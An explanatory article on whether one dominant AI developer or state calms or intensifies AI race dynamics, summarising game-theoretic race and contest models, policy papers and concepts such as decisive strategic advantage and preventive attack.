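# Whether a dominant AI developer or state reduces or increases race dynamics in AI development

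## What do dominance and racing mean in AI development?

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems. They compete for customers, investors, researchers and computer chips. The American and Chinese governments compete too, because both expect AI to shift the economic and military balance. Many researchers fear that this competition will become a race, in which each developer moves faster and tests less than it would think wise if it had no rivals. They disagree about what happens to such a race when one competitor gets far ahead.

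One view is that dominance reduces racing. Rivals who see no way of catching up have less reason to spend heavily and cut corners, and a leader with no close rival can take months to test its models carefully. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues a version of this in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the United States and China. It expects that if Chinese laboratories catch up or come close, firms in both countries will release models sooner and with less safety testing, and governments will hesitate over rules that might slow their own side. It also thinks that talks with China about AI safety go best when the American lead is large. Anthropic competes with Chinese firms and asks in the same paper for tighter controls on the chips they can buy, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. But part of the argument also appears in academic work. In *Are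 we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that each choose to race or pause, and found the incentive to race strongest when the two are almost level.

The opposite answer is that dominance intensifies the race, because a lead big enough to discourage rivals is also big enough to frighten them. Mateusz, in an essay for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, argues that even if the United States could build AI that dominates the world, it should not necessarily try, because other countries would react. The Soviet Union built its own nuclear arsenal after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he expects that China might respond to an American bid for world-dominating AI with a matching project or, at the extreme, a military strike. The leader may also behave differently once it has a position to lose. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026)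 reports that President Trump has opposed calls to slow AI development because, in his view, the United States must not lose its lead over China.

### Four signs of racing

People use the phrase "AI race" loosely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays on AI that could match people across most tasks, has no single definition of it. Its editors cite an article that counts five races between the United States and China alone. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good.

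A usable definition has to separate racing from ordinary hurry. Racing means that actors go faster, or take more risk, than they would choose if rivals did not exist. Nobody can observe that comparison directly. A company may move quickly because its product is useful and customers pay for it, and it might have moved just as quickly with no competitor in sight. What outsiders can observe are four signs:

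- the speed of development, such as the time between one generation of models and the next;
- effort taken from safety, such as shorter testing, or staff and computing power moved to other work;
- new entrants and spending, meaning who joins the contest and how much money the participants put in;
- sabotage or force, from the theft of a rival's models to missiles aimed at its data centres.

None of these signs is proof by itself. Spending rises in any promising industry, and a slow release schedule may reflect a shortage of chips. The signs also don't always move together, which largely explains why both answers above can sound right.

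Roussel and colleagues model two states trying to build superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all economically relevant work. A state that pauses gets maximum safety, while racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They vary how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how harmful a loss of control would be, and how uncertain everyone is about whether superintelligence can be built and by whom. For some values, the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard sees a small chance to overtake and keeps racing. Because an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm both states whoever built it, the leader's pause reduces the danger less than it seems to. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its result depends on the payoffs the researchers chose. It establishes that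 this split can happen but does not measure how often it would.

Force can likewise remain a threat after the other signs of a race have disappeared. A leader that has driven every rival out of the market has ended the competition in spending and new entrants, but a rival that can no longer compete may still be able to do damage. Karl Mueller, in his chapter on preventing attacks in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, remarks that a losing state might gladly accept retaliation against its own weaker AI sector in exchange for damaging a stronger one.

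### Three measures of dominance

The leader is the actor with the most capable AI, and a laggard is an actor behind it that is still competing. The distance between them is the lead, or gap. Dominance is a lead that rivals cannot close soon by their own efforts. In *The Race to What?*, a commentary on the American debate, Bauschard (2026) asks anyone who talks of leading in AI: on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?

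People most often measure a lead in AI in months. A six-month lead means that the one behind needs six months to match what the leader can do today. Anthropic, for example, says that American policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China.

A second measure is the share of inputs, above all computing power, or "compute", which comes from the specialised chips developers use to train and run their models. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance of the world's clusters of these chips as of May 2025, and China had 15 per cent.

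Dominance can also mean the ability to deny others access to AI or the resources needed to build it. The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Segal notes that large AI firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, show how far these measures can diverge. Alder's best model is ten months ahead of Birch's, but Alder owns a tenth of the world's AI chips and Birch owns half. Both buy from the same supplier, which sells to anyone, so neither can exclude the other. Alder leads, but it is doubtful that Alder is dominant, because Birch has the means to catch up and may do so in less than ten months if Alder slows down to test its models. If Birch then bought the supplier and stopped it from selling to Alder, Alder would still be ten months ahead at first but would probably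 lose that lead over the following year.

Measuring a lead in months can also mislead, because the same number of months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Suppose the capability of the best models, on some agreed test, doubles every ten months. Alder's ten-month lead makes its model twice as capable as Birch's. If progress then speeds up so that capability doubles every five months, a ten-month lead makes Alder's model four times as capable.

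The number of competitors is also separate from the size of the lead. A developer a year ahead may have one rival or twenty, and two developers may be nearly tied for the lead whether or not many others trail them.

### Stable gaps and moving gaps

A lead of the same size can create different pressures depending on whether it is expected to change. If everyone expects a leader that is a year ahead to stay a year ahead, neither side gains much by acting this month instead of next, and an agreement that suits both today will probably suit both later. If the gap is widening, the laggard has reason to act now, before its position gets worse. If the gap is closing, the leader has the same reason to act. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that analysts since Thucydides have treated uneven growth, and the resulting shifts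 of power, as a cause of war.

Political scientists use the term "commitment problem" for cases where a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. For example, the leader in AI might offer the laggard a fair share of AI's benefits if the laggard stops competing. If the gap between them is stable, the laggard can punish a breach next year about as well as it can today. If the gap is widening, the laggard knows it will have lost that power by then, so it may refuse terms that would have left both sides better off. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, in which the United States takes steps to convince adversaries that it would not overpower them even if it had the AI to do so. These assurances might only need to hold until the strategic situation changes.

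A lead in AI may widen or narrow over time. Anthropic argues that more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and so find better methods, and that AI systems increasingly help build their own successors, which would let an early advantage compound. But *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) suggests that the front-runner could hit a bottleneck, allowing the others to catch up.

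### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a superiority that lets its holder impose its will on everyone else. In the wording Mateusz quotes, the holder's advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

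This is much harder to achieve than dominance in the sense of the previous pages. Mateusz notes that the United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being much stronger than its opponents. It is harder still against a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined the other side's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that any AI could do this reliably, because the defender can use decoys, move its launchers at random or smuggle weapons in, and the attacker can never rehearse under real conditions.

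Writers disagree about how large a lead would be enough for dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI systems begin to improve themselves very fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are more sceptical in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival that has only today's systems but give no decisive advantage over a rival whose AI is slightly worse, so the leader would need a large and sudden lead, which is hard to get. The disagreement depends mostly on how fast AI can speed up its own development and how easily a more capable model can be turned into a working weapon, and no one has evidence that settles either question.

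But racing may depend more on whether leaders expect a decisive advantage than on whether one is available. As Mueller stresses, leaders who believe a rival is about to gain such an advantage will act on that belief, even if Fearon is right that none is available. Researchers who model races mathematically use a narrower term, decisiveness, for how much a small lead raises the chance of winning the whole prize. A race can be highly decisive in this sense, with a two-month lead greatly raising the chance of winning, even if the winner would come nowhere near ruling the world.

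### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state attacks preventively when it expects the balance of power to worsen later, and pre-emptively when it believes the other side is about to strike. A laggard that bombs a data centre because it fears what its rival's AI will be able to do in three years is acting preventively. If it attacks because it sees the rival preparing to launch missiles, it is acting pre-emptively. Mueller adds that pre-emptive war may be lawful, while preventive war usually is not.

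Writers on AI often blur the distinction between preemption and prevention. Mateusz calls a Chinese strike to keep the United States from acquiring world-dominating AI "pre-emptive," but by these definitions it would be preventive. Roussel and colleagues use "Preemption" for the situation in which two nearly equal states both race, although neither attacks anyone.

A growing lead can provoke a preventive attack. Such an attack could involve bombing, but Mueller also counts cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers as possible means, as long as they go beyond the tools of normal peaceful competition. The laggard might attack, but so might a state that had reached the most advanced AI first and wanted to keep its rivals from getting there.

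### Companies and states

A government can use the law to restrain a race between companies. If each firm would like to test its models for longer but fears losing customers to a competitor during the delay, a government can order all of them to test and fine those that do not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, calls for pacing, which means limiting the growth of capability to a speed that safety work can match. He commits his own company to admitting outside evaluators and asks governments to require the same of the others. The law can also hinder coordination between companies, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of it are legally difficult and will need government support.

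Governments have power over their AI companies, but the extent of that power is unsettled. When Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. This appeared to Segal to be an attempt to punish the firm and intimidate others, but he also warns that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than the officials who regulate them.

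States have no such authority above them. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state with a decisive advantage in AI could replace it with a hierarchy with itself at the top. Until then, a treaty between great powers lasts only while each of them finds it worth keeping. States also have armies. Mueller allows that AI companies might attack their commercial rivals, but their managers would then have to deal with the police. A company that loses may go bankrupt or sell itself to a competitor, whereas a state that expects to lose may fear for its survival and so tolerate some options it would otherwise consider reckless.

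One country can be well ahead of others in AI while its own companies race closely with one another. The United States holds most of the world's AI computing power, and its companies still compete in this way. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of unencumbered firms in an outright race for market share and investors' money, and doubts that Amodei, whose company he considers to be winning, should set the pace. If an American company's closest competitor is another American company a few weeks behind, the pressure on it does not ease because the best Chinese laboratory is many months behind. A national lead would slow development only if the firms inside the leading country slowed down together.

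Amodei accepts that democratic countries can pace AI development only within the limits of their lead over China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he insists no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. On that view, a twelve-month lead allows a delay of at most twelve months, and American companies could use up all of that time competing with each other.

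## Does a larger lead let the leader slow down?

Amodei's limit on pacing rests on the idea that a lead is time the leader can spend testing its models or learning how to control them. Several plans for developing AI safely depend on the same idea. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts plans for dealing with misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) by how much political will each needs and how much time it would free for safety work. Strong international cooperation would allow ten years, and a lead secured by the US government would allow one to three. If only the leading company takes the problem seriously, it can spend its own lead, which he puts at two to nine months.

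A developer that plans to use its lead to slow down later has a reason to build that lead first. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* describes a hypothetical developer, Magma, whose top priority is avoiding catastrophe. Magma still expands its AI capabilities aggressively until AI has made research on AI software several times faster, and only then turns to other options, including a long coordinated pause. The plan works only if Magma actually slows down after racing to that point.

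A developer that can slow down may not want to. Alder, the imaginary developer with a ten-month lead, could stop for ten months, but its managers would first ask what they would lose by the delay and what Birch would do in the meantime. Economists study such questions with game-theoretic models. They describe each developer with a few numbers and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own choice. Two of these models give opposite results on whether a larger lead makes slowing down more attractive.

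### A race for one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a safety level of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance of disaster.

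A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At enmity 0 a team does not mind who wins, at 0.5 it values a rival's success half as much as its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.1. The leader tries a safety level of 0.6. If the laggard accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability 0.6 and the laggard values that success at 0.5, so the laggard's expected value is 0.3. But the laggard could win by lowering its own safety level to just below 0.5, which makes up the 0.1 lead and raises its expected value to almost 0.5. The laggard does better by taking fewer precautions than by accepting defeat, so a leader that wants to win cannot stay at 0.6.

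At a safety level of 0.2, the laggard no longer gains by undercutting. Accepting defeat gives it 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, while undercutting means winning with a safety level just under 0.1, which is worth slightly less than 0.1. The leader can therefore stop cutting safety.

Call the leader's safety level s, the lead d and the enmity e. Accepting defeat is worth s × (1 − e) to the laggard, and undercutting is worth s − d, so undercutting is better when s is greater than d/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of d/e, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 allows 0.8, and a lead of 0.5 or more removes the risk.

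The laggard never wins in this equilibrium, so any disaster comes from the leader's own AI. The leader limits its precautions because, if it took more, the laggard could win by skimping on safety. A larger lead or lower enmity lets the leader take more precautions. At an enmity of 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety, while at an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of only 0.4. With more than two teams, only the gap between the top two matters, although a larger field makes a close second more likely.

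Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random. For two teams at enmity 0.5, with capabilities between 0 and 1, their formula gives a 42 per cent chance of disaster. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, the typical lead doubles while precautions still set a team back by the same amount, and the chance of disaster drops to 23 per cent.

This is a clear case of a lead increasing safety, but it assumes that the leader has no other use for its lead. Once the leader is sure of winning, it gains nothing from being further ahead, so it uses the whole surplus for precautions. Armstrong and colleagues published the paper in *AI and Society* in 2016 and made its lessons conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models.

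### A race with profits along the way

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the leader has something to lose by slowing down. The two economists, responding to Amodei's call for pacing, ask when profit-maximising firms would slow AI development without a government forcing them to.

The model has two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed, slower than that of a racing firm. While the frontier is at or below the threshold, there is no risk of disaster. Once the frontier is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends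 both firms' profits. The hazard may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold. Pausing does not remove the hazard immediately, because an AI model already above the threshold stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

Until a disaster occurs, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit continuously at a rate of e^(αA − βB), where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. The number α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance by the same amount.

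Fudenberg and Koh then examine what they call the pacing strategy, in which the follower (the firm behind) always races. Its progress raises its profits and adds no danger, because the hazard depends only on the frontier. The leader chooses when to stop racing and wait for the follower to draw level. Once the firms are tied, and provided the frontier is not too far above the threshold, both wait for safety to catch up and then advance at the same rate as the threshold.

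Whether firms will stick to this strategy depends on how the danger compares with the growth they give up. Let g be the speed of the safety threshold. If both firms pace instead of racing, the growth rate of their profits falls by (1 − g)(α − β). If only one firm paces, its growth rate falls by a larger amount, (1 − g)α, because its rival does not slow down too. These two amounts divide the outcomes into three regions. Fudenberg and Koh place a race in one of them using its effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as costly as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise over time.

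If the effective hazard is below the lower boundary, racing is an equilibrium and firms tied at the threshold never pace permanently, because the danger is too small to make even mutual restraint worthwhile. Above the upper boundary, pacing is an equilibrium. Permanent racing by both firms is not, because a leader at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. Between the boundaries, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Two tied firms would each do better if both paced, but each races if it expects the other to race.

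An example from the paper falls in this middle region. With α at 2, β at 1 and safety advancing at half the speed of a racing firm, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold and 0.1 ahead of the follower. If the leader paces while the follower races, the leader's profits stay constant, because its own progress adds as much as the follower's progress takes away. The follower soon catches up, and if it keeps racing, the leader has gained only a short safe interval and lost its lead. Fudenberg and Koh value this outcome at 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start, so the leader races.

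The result flips if the leader expects the follower to start pacing once it has caught up. Slowing down is then worth about 0.370, by the formula in the paper's appendix, and the leader prefers it to racing. Putting larger gaps into the same formula shows how the attraction fades:

| Leader's gap over the follower | Value of slowing down at once | Value of racing forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
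| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.344 | 0.345 |
| 0.4 | 0.339 | 0.345 |

Racing is worth the same in every row because the gap never changes when both firms race. Slowing down is worth less as the gap grows because the leader has to wait longer for the follower to catch up. A gap of 0.1 takes 0.2 units of time to close, and a gap of 0.4 takes 0.8. The leader's profits don't grow during the wait, and a longer wait delays the reward, which is safe growth alongside a rival that has also slowed. Once the gap exceeds about 0.29, the leader does better by racing forever. These results assume that the follower will cooperate when it catches up. If it won't, slowing down is worth less than racing in this example at any gap.

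Fudenberg and Koh also diagram the leader's choices by how far the frontier is above the safety threshold and how large the gap between the firms is, for a case where safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm. A leader far above the threshold races forever, because waiting for safety would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. Closer to the threshold, there is a region where it pauses. At the same distance above the threshold, a larger gap can move the leader from pausing to racing, but their proof shows that it can't move the leader from racing to pausing. From some starting points, the leader races for a while and then pauses, much as Redwood Research imagines Magma doing.

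A lead still gives the leader time to slow down in this model. Because the hazard depends on the frontier, only the leader can reduce it by acting alone, and the larger its lead, the longer it can hold the frontier at the threshold before the follower draws level. If the effective hazard is above the upper boundary, a leader at the threshold will use that time because of the danger, whatever the size of its lead. Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety progress and greater patience also favour pacing, although racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

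### Why the two models disagree

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the winner takes a single prize at the end, so any lead beyond what it needs to win is useful only for precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the leader earns more at every moment because it is ahead, and it gives up some of those earnings when it waits. In their example, a lead of 0.3 makes the leader's profits 35 per cent higher than they would be if the follower were level with it.

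AI companies that sell access to their models look more like the second kind of leader, since customers can leave during a pause. A government that expects a single breakthrough to decide the race, and cares only about reaching it first, looks more like the first kind. So does the frontrunner in Roussel and colleagues, which sometimes pauses because it will probably win the race to superintelligence anyway. The same lead could therefore calm a race between states but have little effect on one between companies. The reverse could happen if the company expected to win the whole market and the state wanted to profit from its advantage every year.

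The models also differ in how safety improves. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team makes its own AI safer by taking more care. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at a rate the leader cannot affect, so the leader can only wait. Greenblatt's leading company would use its lead to do safety research. If this research made the threshold rise faster, slowing down would be worth more than in the table above, but there is no guarantee that research would raise the threshold as steadily as Fudenberg and Koh assume. They also assume that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and they note that a firm that counted the harm to everyone else would be easier to persuade to slow down.

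Neither paper fits its model to data, so a gap of 0.29 or a lead of 0.5 does not correspond to any number of months. The models therefore cannot be used to determine whether a twelve-month lead is large enough to make a leader careful or so large that the leader will refuse to give it up. They show only whether a larger lead makes the leader more or less cautious under each set of assumptions. In both models, the leader's caution depends on expecting either that the laggard will not be tempted to undercut it or that the laggard will also slow down once it has caught up.

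### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies often have more capable models than the ones they have released. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new AI model becomes visible to the rival, and starts to earn profits and create danger, only after a fixed delay. The firms start level with each other, at the safety threshold. Each plans to pace as long as what it has seen of its rival is consistent with pacing, and to race forever if it ever sees otherwise.

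A firm that breaks this arrangement can race unnoticed for the length of the delay. By the time its rival responds, it has built a lead, which it keeps because the rival can only match its speed. A longer delay allows a bigger lead and makes cheating more tempting. If the hazard is high enough, pacing can survive any delay, and if it is low enough, pacing fails however short the delay is. In the middle range, pacing can survive only up to a maximum delay. For example, with the profits and safety speed of the earlier example and a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever the frontier is above the threshold, their formula gives a maximum of about 0.61 units of time, long enough for a cheat to get 0.30 ahead.

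Here the profits of leadership discourage caution even before anyone is ahead. Two evenly matched firms that would both prefer to pace may race because each could secretly take the lead. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, follow their research from the inside. Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic would serve as such a commitment if the evaluators told competitors or the public what they found.

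Learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms for which stopping is permanent. If each learns only slowly that the other has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium, and sufficiently fast detection prevents this. But each firm would rather stop second. When the firms also suspect that their rival may never stop, faster detection can initially make matters worse, because each loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and neither wants to go first. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a firm can resume development whenever it likes, so slowing down first is less risky.

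### Leaks, uncertain leads and misjudged risks

In both main models, the laggard closes the gap only through its own work. In practice, rivals can also steal models, hire away researchers and copy published methods. The leader with a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5 could maintain a safety level of 0.8. If it loses half its lead in these ways before it finishes, it has to drop to 0.4 to keep the laggard from undercutting it. This may be why Redwood Research puts extreme security among the first things Magma should prepare. If a leader profits from being ahead, however, such losses might encourage it to slow down. It would lose its lead whether it raced or not, and a cooperative follower would catch up sooner, so it would give up less by slowing down.

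Leaders may also not know how far ahead they are. Armstrong and colleagues solved their model for teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, two such teams both take complete precautions, because a small cut in safety would improve their chances of winning only slightly and neither learns that the other is close behind. With full information, the same teams run a 42 per cent risk of disaster.

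This result depends on the higher score winning for certain. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) vary how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably the higher score wins. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Information about rivals can raise or lower the danger, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close have more reason to cut corners. So a large lead may calm a race only if both sides know how large it is, since a leader that wrongly believes a rival is close behind will cut corners as if it were.

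Both main models also assume that everyone judges the danger correctly. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the effective hazard is 0.9. A leader that believed the hazard was 0.4 would place it below the lower boundary, and would race even against a rival it could trust to slow down. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a laggard that completely ignored the risk of disaster would drop every precaution to win. A leader ahead by 0.4 could then keep a safety level of only 0.4 without falling behind, half of what a more careful rival would have allowed.

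Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds a similar effect in a model where players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The players value winning differently, yet in equilibrium they all choose the same level of activity, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are possible. A player who underestimates the danger would presumably behave much like one who values winning more. If so, a leader that judged the danger correctly could take the same risks as a rival that underestimated it.

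## Do laggards give up or take more risks?

How careful a leader can be depends on what the laggard does. The laggard might stop competing, spend more in the hope of catching up, or release an AI system before it knows how to control it. In models of commercial races, the laggard often gives up, but a state that fears being dominated has more reason to continue. A laggard could also cut its research budget and still release the systems it has already built with little testing, so a fall in its spending does not prove that it has become less dangerous.

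### Why a small lead can end a race

Economists call it the discouragement effect when a follower reduces its effort. Much of the early work on this effect concerned patent races, in which the first firm to complete an invention gets the exclusive right to sell it and the others get nothing. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole showed that even a tiny lead can end such a race in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983).

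Suppose Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers, are working towards the same patent, which takes 20 steps. Alder has completed 11 steps and Birch 10. Each can see the other's progress and can move faster by spending more. If both keep the same speed, Alder gets the patent and Birch has spent its money for nothing. If Birch speeds up, Alder does too, and it can afford to stay ahead because it has fewer steps left. Birch can predict this, so it drops out immediately. Alder then finishes at the speed it would have chosen without a rival.

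The argument fails if Birch can get ahead before Alder responds. If Alder learns of Birch's progress only after a delay, Birch could go from one step behind to one step ahead in the meantime, and Alder would then have the reason to drop out. Economists call this leapfrogging. When it is possible, a close enough follower keeps racing, and the leader cannot relax. Luck can have the same effect, since Alder may get stuck on step 12 while Birch happens to find a shortcut.

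In Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), progress follows predictably from spending, and one competitor typically gives up while the other carries on as if it were alone. The one that gives up may even be slightly ahead, if its rival values the prize more, has lower costs or is more patient. In their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), progress also depends on luck. The follower then stays in the race, but the leader works harder, and both increase their effort as the gap narrows.

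AI development resembles the 1987 model more than the earlier ones because companies conceal their best systems from each other and nobody can predict exactly what the next training run will produce. An AI laggard can also sell a second-best system, whereas the loser of a patent race has nothing to sell. So a small lead is unlikely to make an AI laggard drop out. A large lead could still slow the race, since both sides in the 1987 model reduce their effort as the gap widens.

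### What the laggard stands to lose

A standard model of contests, introduced by the economist Gordon Tullock in 1980, can quantify discouragement. Two sides choose how much effort to make, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If Alder makes 30 units of effort and Birch makes 10, Alder has a 75 per cent chance of winning.

Each side has a stake v, which is the difference it sees between winning and losing, and a cost c for every unit of effort. A side that makes effort x against a rival's effort y therefore expects to gain v × x/(x + y) − c × x. It adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to the expected prize. When both sides do this, the outcome depends only on each side's ratio of stake to cost, r = v/c:

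total effort = (r₁ × r₂) / (r₁ + r₂)

If Alder and Birch each value the prize at 100 and pay 1 per unit of effort, both have a value-to-cost ratio of 100. Total effort is 100 × 100 / 200 = 50, or 25 each. Now suppose Birch falls behind and each unit of effort costs it four times as much because it lacks Alder's chips and AI tools. Birch's ratio drops to 25, and total effort falls to 100 × 25 / 125 = 20. Birch contributes only 4 units of this effort. Alder also cuts its effort, from 25 to 16, because it no longer needs to work as hard to stay ahead.

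But Birch's stake may rise above 100, for example if Birch is a state and fears that a victorious Alder would dominate it. If this fear makes losing four times as bad relative to winning, Birch's stake rises to 400, its ratio returns to 100, and total effort returns to 50, which cancels out the whole effect of the higher costs. The table shows cases in between and beyond, with Alder's stake fixed at 100 and its cost at 1.

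| Birch's cost per unit | Birch's stake | Alder's effort | Birch's effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | 200 | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| 4 | 400 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 800 | 22 | 44 | 67 |

A laggard therefore gets discouraged only if it can tolerate losing. A government that fears for its survival is more like Birch with a stake of 400 or 800, and a bigger lead may raise that stake while also making it harder to catch up. The leader's stake may rise too. If Alder and Birch both value victory at 400 and Birch still pays four times as much for effort, their total effort rises to 80, compared with 50 when they were equals.

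But a laggard that wants to win must also be able to pay for the effort. In the case with a stake of 400, Birch's 25 units of effort cost it 100, four times what Alder spends. If Birch could raise only 40, it would make 10 units, Alder would respond with about 22, and total effort would be about 32. A leader that can make effort expensive enough may discourage even a frightened rival, at least from competing through research.

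Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, points out that a major innovation in weapons can sharply change the distribution of power between states. Her example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile-defence programme begun in the early 1980s, which might have devalued the Soviet nuclear arsenal and left the United States dominant if it had succeeded. A breakthrough like that takes away security the loser already has, so much more is at stake than the value of the new weapon.

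Even so, a weapons race may ease when one side is well ahead. Koubi (1998) found in an earlier article, *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, that countries put more resources into a new weapon when they are level. The leader outspends the laggard, and both tend to increase their effort as the laggard catches up, much as in Harris and Vickers's race with luck.

### Gambling from behind

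Contest models measure effort but leave out the danger that haste creates. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, examines when a state would deploy a risky technology while still behind. In its model, two states advance at random through three levels of knowledge about the technology. In every period, each state can wait or deploy any version its knowledge allows. A more capable version is more likely to win the race, but a version at the limit of a state's knowledge is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the top level can deploy without risk and win.

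Stafford and colleagues assume that losing to the rival is bad for a state, but that a disaster is worse. They value winning at 0, losing at −e and a disaster at −1, where e is the enmity between the states and lies between 0 and 1.

In a simplified version with a single gamble, suppose the laggard will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. In the remaining 70 per cent of cases, nothing happens and the leader wins. With enmity at 0.5, waiting is worth −0.5 and deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.45, so the laggard gambles. With enmity at 0.2, waiting is worth −0.2 and deploying −0.24, so it waits. It also waits if enmity is 0.5 but poor technology gives it only a 5 per cent chance of winning, because deploying is then worth about −0.53.

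The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes the same pattern in the full model. If the states are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners while still behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A state that has caught up can deploy a version that is as capable as the one it would have gambled on before, but that it understands better. It can also hope to reach the safe top level first, so it has less need to gamble.

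A hostile laggard takes the most risk when it is somewhat behind. If it is hopelessly far behind, it may do nothing, and if it is level with the leader, it may be fairly careful. Stafford and colleagues found that the leader sometimes deploys a riskier version of the technology too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In an extension of their model where a disaster harms only the state that causes it, the leader no longer has that reason to hurry, but the laggard still takes risks under similar conditions.

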